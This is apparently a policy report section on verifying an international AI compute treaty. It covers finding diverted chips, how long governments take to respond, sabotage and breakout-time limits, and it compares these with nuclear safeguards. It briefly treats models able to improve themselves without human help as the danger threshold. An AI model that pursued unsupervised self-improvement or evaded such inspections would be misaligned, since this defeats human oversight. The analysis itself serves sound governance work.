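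Inspectors can start looking for halls that could house diverted chips long before any chips go missing. The nuclear method assumes that the receiving hall is already built, so its cooling equipment may have been visible for months. Inspectors could keep a list of suitable halls and visit those first after an alarm. A 2023 estimate cited in the paper put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Twenty teams each visiting one site a day would take 17 to 66 days to visit them all, so inspectors would need some evidence of where the chips had gone.

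Evidence of diversion between inspections might come from whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new technology. But Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A smaller site employs fewer people who could report a violation.

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on keeping track of chips, with searches for secret sites as a supplement. That priority also seems right for timeliness, because a location check or camera could raise an alarm on the first day, while a search might take weeks.

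### Does a smaller site give inspectors more time?

A small site is harder to find, but it also trains more slowly.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Detectability without concealment | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Detectable | 3 hours | 1.2 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly detectable | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Hard to distinguish from other buildings | 12 days | 117 days |
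| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | No distinctive outside feature | 117 days | 3.2 years |

Whether the extra time makes up for a smaller site's lower visibility depends on how quickly the daily chance of detection falls with size. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance per day of finding a site with 10,000 chips. Over the 12 days of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, their overall chance is about 70%. A site with 1,000 chips would take ten times as long, so a daily chance of 1% would give about the same result. If the daily chance were only 0.1%, the overall chance would fall to 11%.

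The trade-off therefore protects inspectors only if a tenfold smaller site is at most ten times harder to find on any given day. Random checks of a chip register roughly meet this condition, because each check is about one tenth as likely to detect a diversion when one tenth as many chips are missing. Satellite searches probably don't meet it, since Clymer's classifier went from finding every site to finding none as the sites got smaller, although it missed only four sites, too few to measure how quickly detection declines with size.

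The time inspectors have also depends on the agreed compute limit. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have almost four months to find a site with 1,000 chips, which may look like a hotel. Under the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, they would have 12 days. If the time allowed for detection stays the same, a stricter limit requires inspectors to find smaller sites.

Better algorithms weaken the trade-off further. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the 117-day run on 1,000 chips would take 13 days two years from now, and the building would be no easier to find. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a site can become more powerful without needing more cooling. Linking several small sites could shorten the run while keeping each building small, though slow connections between them would cancel some of the time saved.

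The trade-off almost disappears when a dangerous model already exists. A site with 1,000 H100s could run 62 copies of a trillion-weight model within hours of the chips being installed. A smaller site could run fewer copies, but the first would start just as soon. To stop the party from starting, inspectors would have to notice the chips leaving or already know about the building.

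## Whether detection would leave time to act

A camera could raise an alarm on the day chips leave a data center, but someone would still have to confirm the loss, decide what to do and reach the chips before a model is finished. With 10,000 H100s and the faster arithmetic assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 12 days. Governments have usually taken months or years to respond to nuclear violations.

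### Wohlstetter's case for timely warning

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in the 1970s that safeguards must not only detect a broken promise but also reveal a government's approach to a bomb while other governments can still act. His article "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" appeared in *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1976–77 (Arms Control Wonk, *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation*, 2009), and *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) reprints it. No inspection can meet Wohlstetter's standard for material that is only hours or days from use in a bomb.

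Wohlstetter was especially worried about governments that broke no rules. A state could lawfully separate plutonium, store it under inspection and put off deciding whether to build a bomb. He estimated that turning the stored compounds into metal would take no more than a week in a plant costing about $1.4 million. Inspectors could account for every gram until then and still give no useful warning. He therefore wanted to change the rules so that states without nuclear weapons could not legally get so close to a bomb. A developer that lawfully holds both a nearly dangerous model and the chips to finish it would pose the same problem.

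American planners had once expected much more time. In their 1946 proposals for international control, they counted on two to three years' warning, partly because they hoped that leaving plutonium in a reactor for longer would spoil it for bombs. Manhattan Project scientists soon qualified that hope, and the technical barrier turned out to be weak. Wohlstetter cited a 1945 memorandum by Robert Oppenheimer to show that even a premature detonation of the first American plutonium design would probably release the energy of about 1,000 tons of TNT.

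The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 includes a test of timely warning for cases where another country wants to separate plutonium from fuel supplied by the United States. American officials must give "foremost consideration" to whether they would learn of a diversion "well in advance" of the time the country could make an explosive device. The law therefore measures warning against when the diverter could finish, but it doesn't specify a number of days. Officials may also weigh other factors, and a 1988 agreement gave Japan 30 years' advance consent to separate plutonium from such fuel, although the IAEA's table gives one to three weeks as the time needed to turn separated plutonium oxide into bomb components.

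Cochran finds that under the IAEA's one-month goal, a state would have finished a weapon before the agency's staff could prepare a report for its Board of Governors or the Board could report to the UN Security Council. He doubts that even the one-year goal for low-enriched uranium would provide timely warning.

### How long governments took to respond

North Korea and Iran show how long the formal route can take. In September 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. In June 2003, the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities.

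| Time after the first finding | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board refers the case to the Security Council | 7 months | 2 years 8 months |
| First Security Council resolution | 8 months | 3 years 2 months |
| First Security Council sanctions | 14 years | 3 years 6 months |

The Council's first resolution on North Korea, Resolution 825, called on the country to honour its obligations but imposed no penalty. The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. In July 2006 it demanded that Iran halt enrichment, and it imposed sanctions on Iran that December.

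Negotiators sometimes got results sooner. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003, four months after the IAEA's report, and North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in 1994. Both disputes concerned undeclared work that was hard to assess, so governments might act faster if a large quantity of declared material suddenly disappeared. But even a response twenty times as fast as the Council's first resolution on North Korea would take 12 days, which is as long as the training run.

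### From an alarm to a stopped run

Anyone responding to an alarm about chips would first have to rule out an innocent cause, such as a power cut or a broken camera. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a government that receives a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar explanation, but Scher and colleagues concede that even five may be too long.

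Responders would then have to establish who was responsible. When an operator misuses chips in the building where they were declared, responders know where the chips are, but the operator may blame a customer who rented them. If the chips have left the building, a thief, a company or the government might have them, and responders also have to find them. A government that took the chips would control much of the evidence.

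The decision could be slower still. Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council. The Council starts with the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Once the Council agrees, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave, though this would not stop anyone from sending the weights over a network.

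Finally, someone has to switch off or seize the chips. The table adds up the time these stages take when responders already know where the suspected hall is.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from the suspected government | 5 days | Treaty limit |
| Council agrees to an inspection | 1 day | Assumption |
| Inspectors get access | 1 day | Treaty limit |
| Inspectors confirm the violation | 1 day | Assumption |
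| Governments decide to act and stop the chips | 2 days | Assumption |
| Total | 10 days | |

A full run on moved chips takes at least 15 days, including installation, so inspectors would have five days to notice the loss and find the hall where the chips were installed. Visiting every large data center in the world could take weeks, so without a good lead they would probably fail. At a declared data center, where the treaty requires continuous monitoring, responders could skip the challenge inspection and save about three days. They would then have five days to notice a 12-day run. None of this would be fast enough if a dangerous model already existed.

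Governments could save up to five more days by not waiting for an explanation, but they would accuse more innocent operators. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, or about one every 18 days. An inspectorate that requested an inspection after every unexplained alarm could soon reach that limit.

### Why a late seizure fails

Once a training run has finished, seizing the chips leaves behind any copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

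Seizing the chips before a training run ends may only delay the run, because a violator could keep copies of the partly trained weights at another site. For example, if responders interrupted a 12-day run on 10,000 H100s, the violator could continue it on 1,000 others.

| Day of seizure | Training still to do | Time to finish on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Three quarters | 88 days |
| 6 | Half | 58 days |
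| 9 | A quarter | 29 days |
| 11 | A twelfth | 10 days |
| 12 | None | Already finished |

Responders who arrive on day 3 gain almost three months to find the other chips, while those who arrive on day 11 gain ten days. Responding just before the deadline is therefore much less useful than the schedule of visits implies.

Seizing chips late can still limit the damage, because each copy of a model needs chips to run. A violator left with 160 of its original 10,000 H100s could run ten copies of a trillion-weight model instead of 625. The seizure would help against an attack that needs hundreds of copies, but not if one copy is enough or if the violator publishes the weights.

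Scher and colleagues' draft would end any use of force once the violator had verifiably surrendered its chip clusters. Negotiators should add a search for model weights, although inspectors could never be certain they had found every copy.

### Enforcement by treaty and by sabotage

The proposed treaty lets parties act even if the Council is deadlocked. Any party may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence of a violation. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Parties should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first, but they may skip these steps in an emergency, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

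If a run took only 12 days, almost every serious case would be an emergency, so parties would have little reason to try the milder measures. The treaty also calls on governments not to retaliate against proper Protective Actions, but a nuclear-armed state seems very unlikely to accept an attack on its data centers without retaliating.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, have less confidence in treaties. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would prohibit, and that an agreement without verification would be ineffective. They expect the major powers to deter one another by threatening to disable any project that seeks AI dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state could begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt a rival's training run, openly launch cyberattacks on its data centers or power plants,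 and finally bomb them.

Sabotage needs no vote, so a state that had already penetrated the project could act as soon as it noticed the run. But the strategy has several weaknesses as an answer to diverted chips:

- A state cannot sabotage a hall it has not found. Hendrycks and colleagues argue persuasively that even a buried supercomputer would be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, but its construction would take years and give rivals time to prepare. A hall for 10,000 chips could be much less conspicuous.
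- They note that training results are hard to predict, which would help a saboteur avoid suspicion. The same uncertainty would make it hard for the saboteur to know whether the attack had worked.
- An attacker could mistake a data center that runs chatbots for a dangerous project. The strategy therefore recommends inspections and other transparency measures, which need some of the same cooperation as a treaty.
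- The covert measures include stealing model weights. That would give the attacker a copy without removing the original.

Governments can use force quickly. In June 2025, the United States joined Israel's attacks on Iranian nuclear sites nine days after they began. But inspectors still cannot account for Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes, and copied model weights would be harder to trace.

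Both papers mention the faster option of letting other governments switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. If each licence lasted one day, any of those parties could veto a renewal and halt a suspected run within a day, whereas a veto under the draft treaty can stop the inspection. But such licences would let each power's rivals shut down its AI industry, perhaps during an unrelated dispute. Scher and colleagues also expect secure controls of this kind to take two to five years to develop.

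### How the 2015 Iran deal aimed for a year

If governments cannot respond faster, they can try to lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a party would need to get from what it may legally hold to the prohibited end point. Before the 2015 Iran nuclear deal (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action), American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Negotiators aimed to raise it to at least a year and keep it there for a decade.

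Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of them, all of its oldest type. It also agreed to limit its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, at no more than 3.67% enrichment. That stock would contain about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity.

A rough calculation shows where the year comes from. By Cochran's figures, making one significant quantity from natural uranium takes 4,021 to 5,422 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, with less work needed if the state wastes more of the uranium. Iran's centrifuges each produced roughly 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would need 11 to 14 months. Cochran's figure for the Pakistani design they were based on is two units a year, and at that rate Iran would have needed only five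 to six months. A fuller estimate must also include the permitted stock and any stored centrifuges Iran could reinstall.

The official estimate covered the time to enrich enough uranium for one bomb at known plants. It was cautious because it left out the time needed to build the bomb, but optimistic in not counting hidden plants. The deal let inspectors monitor uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture for decades to guard against hidden plants.

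The deal also set deadlines for responding. Iran could delay access to a suspected site for at most 24 days. A complaint could then go through about 35 days of dispute procedures. UN sanctions would return 30 days after that unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The whole process could take about three months, well within the year.

This breakout time lasted only as long as the limits did. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and by February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days. Inspectors saw much of the decline as it happened and their warnings were timely enough, but governments did not restore the limits.

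### A breakout time of two to three years for AI

A proposal published online in September 2026 would apply this approach to AI. The proposed agreement would set its limits so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best permitted model would need two to three years to build a dangerous one. Under the proposal, a model is dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks on people.

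The author wants such a wide margin because AI increasingly helps researchers build better AI, so the last part of the work may go fastest. The author wants the true breakout time to be at least one year so that slow institutions have time to react. If a three-year estimate were three times too long, there would still be one year to act, but a one-year estimate with the same error would leave only four months. The author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary.

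Enrichment also gets easier as it goes on, but physicists can calculate by how much. Nobody has a similar calculation for AI.

The agreement could lengthen the breakout time by letting each party hold fewer chips or by permitting only weaker models. In the proposal's example, allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given number of chips might be about as safe as allowing Anthropic's less capable Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The authorities might order developers to delete the best permitted model if someone leaked a much more efficient training method, and they would reduce the number of chips allowed if someone published a model above the limit.

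### Can anyone estimate it?

The author guesses that developers are one to two years from self-improving AI at the current pace. Take 18 months for a leading developer, and suppose that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The formula used earlier for a hidden project can be turned round. If the computing needed falls by a factor of *k* each year, a project that finishes in *T* years faces

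(*k*^*T* − 1) / ln *k*

years of work with today's algorithms on the same chips. In this case the answer is 3.8 years. The table shows how far the developer's chips would have to be cut to meet the target, depending on how much algorithmic progress it could still use.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Breakout time with present chips | Chips it could keep for a 2-year target | For a 3-year target |
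|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 years | All | All |
| 1.73-fold | 2.1 years | All | Half |
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | Half | A sixth |

Stopping algorithmic progress would be enough to meet either target, but inspectors would have to know that it had stopped. If secret progress continued at the full rate, a three-year breakout time would require the developer to give up five sixths of its chips.

The starting guess matters just as much. If the developer were nine months away instead of 18, it could keep only a twentieth of its chips under the three-year target. The calculation also ignores any further speed-up from AI research assistants, which was the main reason for the wide margin.

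Nobody can yet estimate this interval well enough to write it into a treaty as a fact. For the hidden project discussed earlier, estimates based on reasonable assumptions ranged from three years to more than a decade. Negotiators could still use a breakout time as a target, with cautious assumptions and regular reviews, but this would be a judgement that each side could dispute whenever the limits became inconvenient.

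The proposal's second way to gain time, leaving a violator with a weaker model to start from, would probably add only months. The violator could still use the best published model, which by the proposal's estimate is six to eight months behind the leading private ones. Most of a two- to three-year interval would therefore have to come from restricting chips and research.

### Who would accept the cost?

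Epoch AI estimates that data centers cost $44 billion per gigawatt of power, including equipment and buildings. A developer that switched off five sixths of its chips would therefore leave about $37 billion of that investment idle for every gigawatt it had. It would also lose most of its capacity to serve customers, unless the agreement let it keep using some of the chips under monitoring.

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, and it could buy reactor fuel abroad. The United States and China would have to restrict their own leading companies, and no outside power could offer them a comparable reward. Deleting the best models would set the leaders back more than their followers, so American companies would have particular reason to object. Fear of a shared catastrophe might persuade both governments, but neither has shown that it is willing to accept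 these losses.

Scher and colleagues also considered a stricter approach, in which governments would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. They estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips under monitoring instead, because the longer breakout time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI. They acknowledge that even this treaty would require the United States to give up its lead in AI and would impose costs on industry, and that the political will for it does not exist.

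That choice leaves the breakout time short, so their treaty depends on fast detection and a credible threat of force. Limiting the connections between chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would lengthen the breakout time for new training without switching the chips off.

No agreement or law in force in December 2026 sets a timeliness goal or a minimum breakout time for AI chips. The draft treaty would let the Executive Council limit annual chip production so that stockpiles did not make breakout too quick, but it gives no figure and leaves the Council to decide what counts as too quick.
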